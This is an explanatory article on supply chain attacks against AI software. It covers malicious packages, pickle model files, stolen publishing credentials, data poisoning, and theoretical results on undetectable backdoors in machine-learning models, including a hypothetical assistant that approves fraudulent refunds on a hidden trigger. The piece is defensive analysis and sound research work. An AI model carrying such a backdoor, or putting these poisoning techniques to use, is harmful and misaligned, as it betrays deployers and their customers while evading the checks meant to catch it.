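# Supply chain attacks on AI software: hidden dependencies, many vendors and divided responsibility

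## What an AI software supply chain is and how an attack passes through it

A software supply chain is all the components, tools, people and services involved in making and delivering a piece of software. Almost no program today is the work of one organisation. Developers download packages (bundles of code that other people publish for reuse), use tools that others maintain, and run the result on rented machines. In a supply chain attack, the attacker corrupts something the victim gets from a trusted supplier, and the victim then installs it during normal work.

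An attack on the American company SolarWinds helped make supply chain attacks widely known. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had put malicious code into updates of its network-management program, Orion. SolarWinds sent the updates out as its own, exposing about 18,000 organisations. The attackers went on to break into a much smaller number, including fewer than ten US government agencies by the official count of January 2021. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

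XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, depended largely on one volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 published two with a hidden way into machines that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Both releases came from the right place under the right name, so checking their origin would not have helped.

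AI systems have the same exposure and more. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines the chain as the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves every part of the system, from the first collection of training data to the final answer. It divides the chain into four layers: data acquisition, training, inference (running the trained model and whatever surrounds it) and shared infrastructure beneath the other three. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with seven partner agencies also counts the data, the models, the hardware and outside services as links. On that wider view, an AI component is anything an AI system's makers build it from or connect it to: a package, a model, a dataset, a prompt template, a tool or an online model service.

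### One assistant and its suppliers

A hypothetical furniture retailer puts an assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and, within limits, issues refunds. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, usually without having made its components. Its engineers start from a base model, which a laboratory trained and published as a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A checkpoint is one saved version of that file. The engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on examples of good customer service. The assistant sends difficult questions to larger models on other companies' computers through a gateway, which is software that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the access keys for all of them. Most of what the engineers download comes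 from registries, which are public services such as PyPI for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages and Hugging Face for models.

| Component | Who makes it | What the retailer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An AI laboratory | The file and its published description, but rarely the full training data |
| Fine-tuning data | The retailer, plus a labelling firm it pays | Every example, but not who wrote the labels or what happened to them before delivery |
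| Search index over help pages | The retailer, using another firm's model to turn text into numbers | Its own documents; the index itself is unreadable |
| Python packages | Companies and volunteers, most of them strangers to the retailer | Most of the source code, far more than anyone will read |
| Gateway | An open-source project or a vendor | The code, if it is open, and the settings, but not what the model providers do with a request |
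| Agent tools (actions the model can trigger) | The retailer for refunds, a courier company for parcel tracking | The courier's description of its tool and the replies, but not the courier's code |
| Container image (the packaged environment in which it all runs) | A chip maker or Linux distributor, with the retailer's additions on top | The contents, if somebody unpacks and scans them |
| Cloud host | A cloud company | Its own settings and logs, but not the host's internal systems |
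| Registry | A foundation or a company | Which account uploaded a file and when, but not who was really using the account |

Code is the most open part of this list, but the retailer will still not have read most of it. Its engineers might choose thirty packages by name, but those need other packages, which need others in turn, and the installer fetches them all. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a container image can also stack several older images and draw on several registries, and that no single list covers everything inside it.

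An engineer can work out what a prompt template or a script will do by reading it, but Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can infer the behaviour of a checkpoint, the file that stores a model's weights, from inspection alone. A matching digital fingerprint shows only that the file arrived unaltered.

Documentation could fill some of these gaps. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how its makers produced it, and a signed statement of provenance is called an attestation. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains (SBOM for software, AIBOM when the list includes models and data). The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require and maintain both kinds of list, or something equivalent. This is reasonable advice for dealing with a vendor under contract, but the retailer has much less power to require such lists from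 a volunteer who gives a package away.

### Installing, opening and publishing

Most attacks enter when somebody installs a package or opens a model file, or when a supplier publishes a new version.

Installing a package often runs code as well as copying files. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the npm installer used to automatically run any setup scripts in a project's dependencies, including transitive ones. Such scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the developer's machine, but they also allowed a stranger's code to run before the developer had used the package at all. Version 12, which became generally available in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the developer has approved them, as described in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change does not stop malicious code in the body of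 a package, which runs when the developer's own program calls it.

Attackers can exploit a feature of Python, the language used for most AI work. A package can install a small file ending in .pth, which Python reads each time it starts. These files are meant to list folders where Python should look for code, but Python also immediately executes any line in them that begins with "import", according to Warsaw (2026) in *PEP 829*, a formal proposal to change the language. Planted code therefore runs whenever anyone starts Python in that environment, even for an unrelated task. Warsaw proposed phasing out such lines over three years and replacing them with a separate file that names a specific function to run at startup. He concedes that a malicious package could still use the new file, but auditors could see more easily where code will run. The proposal was accepted in April 2026 for Python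 3.15, according to the unofficial Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, so on Warsaw's timetable .pth files will still be able to run code for some years. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder described installing a package as "an act of trust" when commenting on an attack of this type in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

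Opening a model file can run an attacker's code, even though a model is only a large collection of numbers. This can happen with pickle, a Python file format long common for models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle stores a sequence of instructions for rebuilding data, which Python carries out in order. Some of those instructions import functions and others call them, and the format does not restrict the choice to harmless functions. An attacker can therefore add a few instructions to a working model, and the person who loads it gets the expected model while the added code runs unnoticed. Python's *pickle* documentation tells users never to open a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source.

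*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how model files for Keras, a machine-learning library, can carry small custom functions with the same weakness as pickle. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode, but they still load the vulnerable code when the file comes from an old version.

Registries scan uploads for malicious code. Hugging Face's scanner lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. The company says this method is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user. Scanners can also flag harmless models. Hugging Face notes in its *Third-party scanner* documentation, which covers a tool from the security company JFrog, that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A flagged model is one that a scanner has marked as dangerous to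 load or run, and some flagged models are harmless, so a count of "malicious models" based on flags will include some harmless ones.

The remaining moment happens out of the deployer's sight. A release pipeline (often called CI/CD) is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. Typically, a developer approves a change, and the pipeline fetches the code, installs whatever the code needs, runs the tests and builds the package. It then uploads the package to the registry, logging in with a credential, which is a secret such as a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. Customers' machines start downloading the new version within hours, sometimes minutes.

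An attacker inside the pipeline can add code between the fetching and uploading steps. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that the product will then carry a valid signature, because the legitimate system built it. They add that one pipeline in an AI company may publish packages, export model checkpoints, build container images and deploy the live service, so a single break-in can reach all of these. An attacker who has stolen the right credential may not need to touch the build. Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that in October 2026 hackers used stolen tokens to push and approve malicious packages of the gateway LiteLLM.

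Registries are trying to make stolen credentials less useful. npm has offered tokens that skip two-factor authentication (the second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) so that pipelines can publish unattended. GitHub plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly around January 2027, after which they will only be able to submit a release for a person to approve. GitHub recommends trusted publishing instead, which removes the long-lived token but lets the pipeline request access for itself, so anyone who controls the pipeline can do the same. Paulsen told Help Net Security that a build system that can obtain new cloud tokens is "itself a credential", and that replacing the stored passwords after a break-in is not enough. The same applies to a pipeline that uses trusted publishing.

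### What attackers are after

The attacker's simplest aim is to run code on the victim's machine, perhaps to mine cryptocurrency, copy files or destroy something. This aim is not specific to AI, though machines used for AI tend to have expensive processors and a lot of data.

Attackers may instead want credentials, mainly for the access they give to other systems. A developer's laptop or a release pipeline holds credentials that can be used to publish other software. The gateway in the retailer's assistant is also an attractive target because it holds the keys to every model provider the retailer uses.

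The aim specific to AI is to change how a model behaves. Poisoning means planting material in training data or in a component so that the resulting system misbehaves. It may make the model worse in general or only on a particular subject. It may also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known research example in which a model recognises stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when someone puts a yellow square on one. Similarly, the retailer's assistant might approve any refund request containing a certain odd phrase, yet pass every ordinary test.

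These aims call for different precautions. A file format that holds only numbers prevents a model file from running code when it is opened, but it doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers. A model that behaves well can still come in a pickle file containing code that steals passwords.

The importance of the third aim is debatable. Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, think that attackers are shifting towards manipulating the output of AI systems. But they warn that much academic work on fooling models ignores operational conditions and may fail in practice. They add that someone who already has access to a system can often do the same damage by more ordinary means, such as editing the model's parameters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further and treats training data poisoning as something adversaries already do, though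 it names no victim in its guidance. Credential theft is much easier to document, because the thief usually has to send the stolen credentials somewhere.

### How one stolen credential travels

The following chain is invented, but each step uses a mechanism described above. A volunteer maintains a small Python package that parses dates. An attacker tricks the volunteer into revealing her PyPI token and uses it to publish a version containing malicious code. A company that makes a gateway uses the package, and its release pipeline installs the latest version every night before running tests. The malicious code runs inside the pipeline, finds the token the company uses to publish the gateway, and sends it to the attacker, who releases a corrupted gateway. A consultancy sells a container image for customer-service assistants that includes the gateway. Its weekly rebuild adds the corrupted version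 to the image, which the furniture retailer then downloads.

The retailer has a contract with the consultancy and may have heard of the gateway, but it has never heard of the date package or its maintainer. The maintainer doesn't know the retailer exists either, so neither would think to warn the other. Everyone along the way installed the real package from the real registry. The attacker now has the retailer's keys to its model providers and possibly its customers' conversations.

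Attackers have automated part of this. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by a London law firm, describes malware that takes a victim's publishing identity, looks up which other packages that identity controls, and tries to republish them with itself inside. But the chain is fragile. The attack would have stopped at the gateway company if it had used a fixed version of the date package instead of taking the latest. The attack also fails if the registry removes the corrupted package before the next supplier installs it. In the article's October 2026 case, researchers caught the malicious release about eleven minutes after publication.

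### What each kind of evidence can answer

The retailer's head of security could use three kinds of research to judge how worried to be. Structural analysis, such as Cesarano and Monperrus's map of the layers, shows where an attacker could get in, but not whether anyone has tried. Measurement studies show scale, such as how many outside packages a typical AI product needs and how many products share the same one. Experiments can help show whether a poisoned dataset could change her model, but she has to check how closely the researchers' conditions resemble her own.

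Case reports establish that a particular attack happened and usually how. Security companies with something to sell write many of them, and attacks that nobody noticed go unreported. Counts and surveys are needed to judge whether attacks are becoming more common, but their figures can rise either because more people are attacking or because more people are looking for attacks. Tests of defences show how a tool performed against the attacks that the testers chose. Laws and contracts can establish who owes what to whom, but not whether a supplier in another country would ever pay.

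## Why AI components are harder to check than ordinary software

When a maintainer releases a new version of a Python package, the furniture retailer's engineers can compare it with the old one and see which lines changed. If the laboratory behind the retailer's base model publishes a new checkpoint, the same comparison yields billions of slightly different numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the model has become more polite or has learned to approve fraudulent refunds.

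Cesarano and Monperrus base their argument on the difference between "symbolic" components, which people can read, and "trained" ones, whose behaviour comes from data and a partly random process. Trained components include checkpoints and everything derived from them, such as adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. The two researchers identify four properties that ordinary software supply chains have and AI supply chains lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability. Some of their examples are hypothetical, and their claim that nobody can reproduce a training run now looks too strong.

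### Verifiability: what a matching hash proves

A component is verifiable if an outsider can confirm that it is what its producer claims. The usual tool is a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A hash is computed only from the finished file, so it cannot show what data or procedure was used in training. A laboratory that unknowingly trained a poisoned model would still publish a correct hash for it.

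Outsiders can check ordinary software if its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. They can compile the program again and compare its hash with that of the published file. A mismatch exposes tampering with the build machine, even if the attacker left the source code alone.

Cesarano and Monperrus imagine the equivalent attack on a model. An attacker breaks into a laboratory's training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor, which the laboratory's systems sign as usual. A suspicious customer repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different hash. The hashes would have differed even if the laboratory's checkpoint had no backdoor, so she can't tell from the mismatch whether it was tampered with.

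The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision and round after each operation. In double precision, which holds about sixteen significant digits, the representable numbers just above 10^16 are 2 apart. There is no slot for 10^16 + 1, so the computer rounds it back to 10^16. Therefore:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Repeating a training run on different hardware can produce a different model. Training consists largely of long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in an order that depends on the hardware, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026). That order affects how the result is rounded. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add, and in the random numbers they generate from the same seed. Most of the rounding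 differences are tiny, but they can grow because every training step starts from the result of the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of a model's starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters so that outsiders can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits, although Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training is "inherently non-reproducible". The Gensyn team fixed the order of every sum, made different chips follow the same rounding rules, and kept the training data in the same order however many machines were running. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record. The run had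 80,957 steps, so the developers hope that many volunteers will each check a few.

The developers report that reproducible training was about five times slower than an optimised conventional run on the same machines. That figure understates the slowdown, because the reproducible run used 8-bit arithmetic and the conventional run used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, reproducible training was about twelve times slower on a single machine. The team could train on only about a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores worse on benchmarks. The library that performs the reproducible arithmetic is also proprietary, even though the project is about public auditing.

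The slowdown from making training reproducible may shrink. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training on AMD and Nvidia chips, often at higher speed than standard 16-bit training, though its 4-bit format probably accounts for much of the speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. This is a weaker property than Open-1B's, because a run can repeat exactly on its owner's machines and still give different results on anyone else's. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most widely used training library, is guaranteed to give repeatable results only within one release on one platform.

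A developer can make training reproducible by planning and budgeting for it from the start, but nobody can add reproducibility to the checkpoint that the retailer has already downloaded. Even an exact replay shows only that the declared data and procedure produced the model. If the declared data is poisoned, the replay will reproduce the backdoor.

### Versioning: undeclared couplings and unchanged names

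A normal package lists the versions of other packages it works with, and the installer enforces this. Developers can also save a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything installed, and use it to restore an earlier setup. Many AI components depend on each other in ways that no such file records. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on, and a prompt template may depend on the model answering in a particular format.

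The retailer's search index depends on its embedding model in this way. The model turns each help page and each customer question into a list of numbers, and the system looks for the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If an engineer upgrades the model but forgets to rebuild the index, the system compares questions processed by the new model with pages processed by the old one, so closeness is no longer a good measure of relevance. As long as both models produce lists of the same length, the search keeps running but returns less relevant pages.

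The problem is worse when another company runs the model. The retailer sends difficult questions to outside providers, and a provider can replace a model without changing its name. The retailer tuned its prompts and refund limits to the old model. It can't restore that model the way it can restore its own components, because the model exists only on the provider's computers.

As an example, Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The model has long been superseded, and the result needs careful interpretation. The first version of the test contained only primes. Critics pointed out that a model could score almost perfectly by always answering "prime", then appear to collapse when its habitual answer switched, even if its mathematical ability had not changed. The researchers later added composite numbers,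 and the 84% and 51% figures come from that revised test. Even so, a change in a model's habitual answers can harm a business that relies on it as much as a loss of ability would.

Cesarano and Monperrus also overstate the case when they say that users had no earlier version to go back to, because OpenAI offered developers dated versions at the time. Choosing a dated version protects the retailer until the provider withdraws it, as long as the provider does not change that version.

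### Observability: failures without an error message

When packages in ordinary software are incompatible, the program often fails to compile, or it crashes with an error message that points to the faulty part. An AI system with a mismatched or degraded component usually keeps running and produces plausible text.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical case that would fit the retailer. The retailer's assistant starts giving worse answers about deliveries. In the same two weeks, one team rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, another tightened the filter on the assistant's replies, and a third edited its instructions. Monitoring shows normal response times and few errors, so the engineers may hear of the problem only from customers. Even then, they can't tell which change caused it, because nobody recorded which component versions produced each reply.

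The researchers propose labelling every reply with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filter used to produce it, and watching for changes in behaviour, such as how often the assistant refuses requests. They say mainstream tools for running models do neither. Better records would help with an attack that makes the model's answers worse in general, which the team could otherwise mistake for its own error. They would help much less against a backdoor, because the replies stay normal until somebody uses the trigger.

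### Traceability: which models came from this data?

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had already used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all of those models because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

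Models can be derived from other models in complicated ways. Developers fine-tune one model to make another, merge several by averaging their weights, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. A distilled model can inherit the larger model's faults, even though its maker may never have seen the larger model's training data. Registries and record-keeping tools capture only some of these relationships, and companies have reasons not to disclose the rest. The training data may be under a restrictive licence, the training method may be a trade secret, and disclosure may invite lawsuits.

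### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no feasible test can detect a backdoor in a finished model. This makes it more important for customers to know how a model was trained.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

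The broader of the two main theorems concerns an observer who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. Under that assumption, an attacker can put a backdoor in any classifier, whatever the training method. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Without the signing key, no efficient observer can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree, and seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help in making a new one. Someone who can open the model may well notice the added component, which the researchers didn't try to hide.

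The other theorem covers an observer who can read all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure on the prescribed data and changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible and that newer forms of encryption rely on for their security. Each random feature passes through a cosine. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign and the decision flips.

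So checking the data and the algorithm isn't enough. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or confirm that they were random. A published seed and generator, like those used for Open-1B, should give an attacker much less opportunity for this trick.

These theorems don't show that any model in use has such a backdoor, or that backdoors in general are undetectable. The result for people who can read the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than the retailer's language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness in the Fourier-feature construction. Although the backdoor is hidden, the key gives no real advantage, because an outsider without it can efficiently find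 manipulated inputs at least as good as the key holder's.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for deeper networks, under which even an observer with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling the altered model from a clean one. The key holder can make very different inputs produce almost identical outputs, which could help a forbidden item pass as a harmless one. But the theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. Normal language models don't meet these conditions.

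*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) mentions a construction that extends to language models, but it requires a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the idea to more modern networks but does not fully prove that the backdoor stays hidden from an observer who can read the weights. Since 2022, the theory has moved closer to the systems people use, but none of these papers gives a practical, fully proven method for hiding a backdoor in a large language model from someone who can read its weights.

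An attacker who can only plant poisoned training data is more constrained. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter solely through the labels on training examples. The model must learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable secret rule and the largest training sample, attacker and defender reached 85–94% accuracy and were never more than three percentage points apart. With a rule designed to be unlearnable, neither did better than guessing.

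This is encouraging, but the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an unsuspecting retailer has none. In Kaneko's tests, an existing search technique could generate useful examples for simpler triggers, but it mostly failed when the trigger required ten separate phrases to appear together.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

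One example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at a maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. Each attempt takes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. The user never learns which inputs were faulty. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains little, because the user never asks the program for x + y directly.

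The same approach can provably clean a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model that they can't check directly, so the method works however malicious the model is. But the true relationship between questions and answers has to be simple enough for the effect of the random value u to cancel out, and it is hard to see what could serve as u in a conversation about a late sofa. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

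The 2022 paper also suggested adding random noise to copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a bigger trigger.

### How much of this is special to AI

Ordinary software can be hard to check too. SolarWinds customers couldn't read Orion's source code, and the corrupted releases of XZ Utils went unnoticed for weeks even though most of its code was public. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford regards AI as a subset of software. Preliminary findings in its *AI Supply Chain*, based on interviews with people behind current bill-of-materials initiatives, suggest revising existing security frameworks instead of inventing new ones. Confirming the integrity of every element of an AI system is still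 one of the main challenges listed in the findings.

Much of an AI pipeline behaves like ordinary software. Cleaning a dataset, converting a model to another file format and quantising it can all give the same output every time, so an outsider can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend doing this, which would confine the uncertainty to the training step. Donaghy and colleagues note that the makers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia publish their training data and training recipes as well as their weights. A user with enough money could use these to train a similar model, though not an identical one, and could at least search the data for poisoned examples.

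Vendors can also change ordinary software without notice. The courier company in the retailer's system could alter its parcel-tracking service overnight, but the retailer can test that service with questions that have definite answers, such as where a known parcel is. The retailer can't write down the correct reply to everything a customer might say to the assistant, so a change in the model is harder to notice and to prove.

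The difference in tracing is larger. When researchers found a serious flaw in the logging package Log4j in 2021, companies struggled for weeks to work out which of their products contained the package, but they could at least scan for its files. A trained model doesn't contain the files of the datasets it was trained on. If the developer kept no record of them or won't share it, the retailer has no dependable way to work out from the weights which datasets were used.

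The most important difference is who can read the component. Customers can't read a closed program's source code, but the vendor can show it to an auditor. Even without the source code, specialists can break the compiled program into instructions with defined meanings, as investigators did with the malicious code in Orion. A laboratory can give an auditor all of a model's weights, but the auditor will then know only as much about what they contain as the laboratory does, and the laboratory may not know about a backdoor.

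## Measurements of how much AI systems depend on outside components

The furniture retailer's engineers may have picked thirty packages by name, but they probably couldn't say how many others came with them or which models their base model came from. Researchers have begun to count these dependencies across public AI software. They can count only what developers publish or declare, so they miss many. Some of their totals also include components that few companies would use together.

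### Packages behind 48 projects

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much code supports a complete AI system, from collecting data to answering users. They listed the jobs involved, such as scheduling training runs, storing vectors for search and serving the finished model. They then used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, showed that somebody used it in production. This left 48 projects, which together covered every job, and they fixed each one at a specific release.

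The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, about 97 per project. Cesarano and Monperrus used the standard installers for six packaging systems, including PyPI and npm, and found that these dependencies lead to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages behind them, which an operator doesn't choose, add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

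For projects written in C and C++, the count includes only direct dependencies, not the components that those dependencies rely on. It omits anything a program needs only while running, such as a graphics driver, because package managers don't list it. It also excludes models and datasets.

For most companies, though, 392 million lines is far too high an estimate. Few would run the whole stack, although each of its 48 projects may be common, because it has to fill every role, including large-scale training. The retailer fine-tunes one model and rents much of the rest. Shared infrastructure, such as software for running containers and collecting logs, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, and a company would need much of that for an ordinary website too. Cesarano and Monperrus did not measure a comparable stack without AI, so their figures can't show how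 much code AI adds.

Lines of code are a poor guide to risk, because a program may never run most of the code in a package it installs. The number of packages is a better guide, because an attacker who takes over the account behind any one of them may get code into the whole system. However, one maintainer often controls several packages, so this number can overstate how many separate accounts an attacker could target.

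### Model family trees

An AI model can be built from an earlier model, which is a different kind of dependency from relying on a software package. Hugging Face lets developers label an upload with the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. In other families, some models were nearly 40 generations from the original.

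A company that downloads a model from deep in such a tree depends on everyone who altered it along the way. Any of them could have introduced a fault, deliberately or not.

The labels don't give a reliable count of how many models derive from others. A model without a label may be original, or it may have a parent that its developer didn't declare. Since few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, undeclared parents are probably common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels to look for the ancestors of 148,729 models that at least one user had liked. The search added only 3,517 models that were not already in the group, but it would have missed any undeclared parents. Laufer and colleagues treated different sizes of the same developer's model as separate families unless someone had linked them,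 even though such models may share training data.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using the configuration file that comes with a model to fill in missing labels. It also cites work by Ajibode and colleagues, who found that a small set of base architectures lies behind a vast proportion of models, without consistent version numbers or lineage records. However, two models can share an architecture, or design, without sharing any weights, so a common architecture is a clue to ancestry but doesn't show that one model inherited another's backdoor.

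### Missing documentation

About 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card, a page where the developer describes what the model does and how it was made. Models in family trees almost always had one, so most of the models without a card had no recorded relatives. But a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

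Information about training data is much scarcer. Jewitt and colleagues looked for it in the records of 152,246 models, which were the liked models and their ancestors. Even after counting datasets declared by a model's ancestors, they could link only about 26% of the models to an identifiable dataset. Nearly a fifth of the dataset names they collected matched nothing they could find on Hugging Face.

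Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid trained annotators to read the documentation of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The 39% is higher than the 26% found with a different measure, perhaps partly because the most popular models have better documentation than the rest. Annotators can also find a dataset mentioned in a paragraph of text, whereas software looking for every model trained on a poisoned dataset usually needs a filled-in field.

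*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2,942,466. It used a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, to generate an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each model. Every required field was filled in, but those fields cover little more than the document's structure and the model's identity. Fields for the model's limitations and safety risks were often empty. The tool can only reorganise what the developer has published, so a company could receive a formally valid AIBOM with almost no information about how the model was made.

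Licences also indicate how well information survives as people reuse each other's work. Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. A permissive licence lets anyone reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. In the chains where every part was labelled with such a licence, about 96% of the datasets and about 96% of the models lacked the full licence text. For comparison, the researchers cite earlier work that found incomplete licences in 13% of PyPI packages and 7% of npm packages.

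Even when a dataset had complete paperwork, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its copyright notice. Only 6% of applications kept the notice from a properly documented model. Laufer and colleagues found that the child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Most of these changes were to more permissive licences, sometimes against the parent's terms.

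A copyright notice names whoever made a component, but most applications drop it. The omission is a legal problem and doesn't make a model unsafe. But if somebody later finds a backdoor in the original model, its maker can't easily identify which applications need a warning without the notice.

### How concentrated the supply is

Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, so the team had better data than outsiders but also an interest in how the site appears. They counted at most one download per user per day, because automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly. For most comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps requesting some of these without anyone really using them.

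Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share has since become marginal, although concentration began to rise again in 2025. Ten developers accounted for about 53% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, a total I calculated by adding the published shares.

 The most downloaded single model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8%.

The largest developer account in that period belonged to lmstudio-community, a group that mainly repackages other people's models. It had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Such groups convert models into formats that run on ordinary computers, often by quantising them. The three largest of these groups together had over 22% of downloads. A company may choose a model because it trusts the laboratory that trained it, then download a copy that volunteers have converted. The copy's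 hash won't match that of the laboratory's original, so the company would have to repeat the conversion to check it.

How concentrated the supply looks depends on the attack. If an attacker steals an account, what matters is the share of downloads that come from that account. When a base model has a backdoor, the relevant share also includes downloads of every model derived from it, whoever uploaded them. Longpre and colleagues can calculate both shares, but the second requires knowing which models each model was derived from.

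Nearly all of these studies rely on Hugging Face because so many open models are distributed through it. Container images are another point of concentration. Nvidia publishes images that, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, often serve as a shared base for both training and running models. A corrupted base image could therefore affect both.

### Where flagged models turn up

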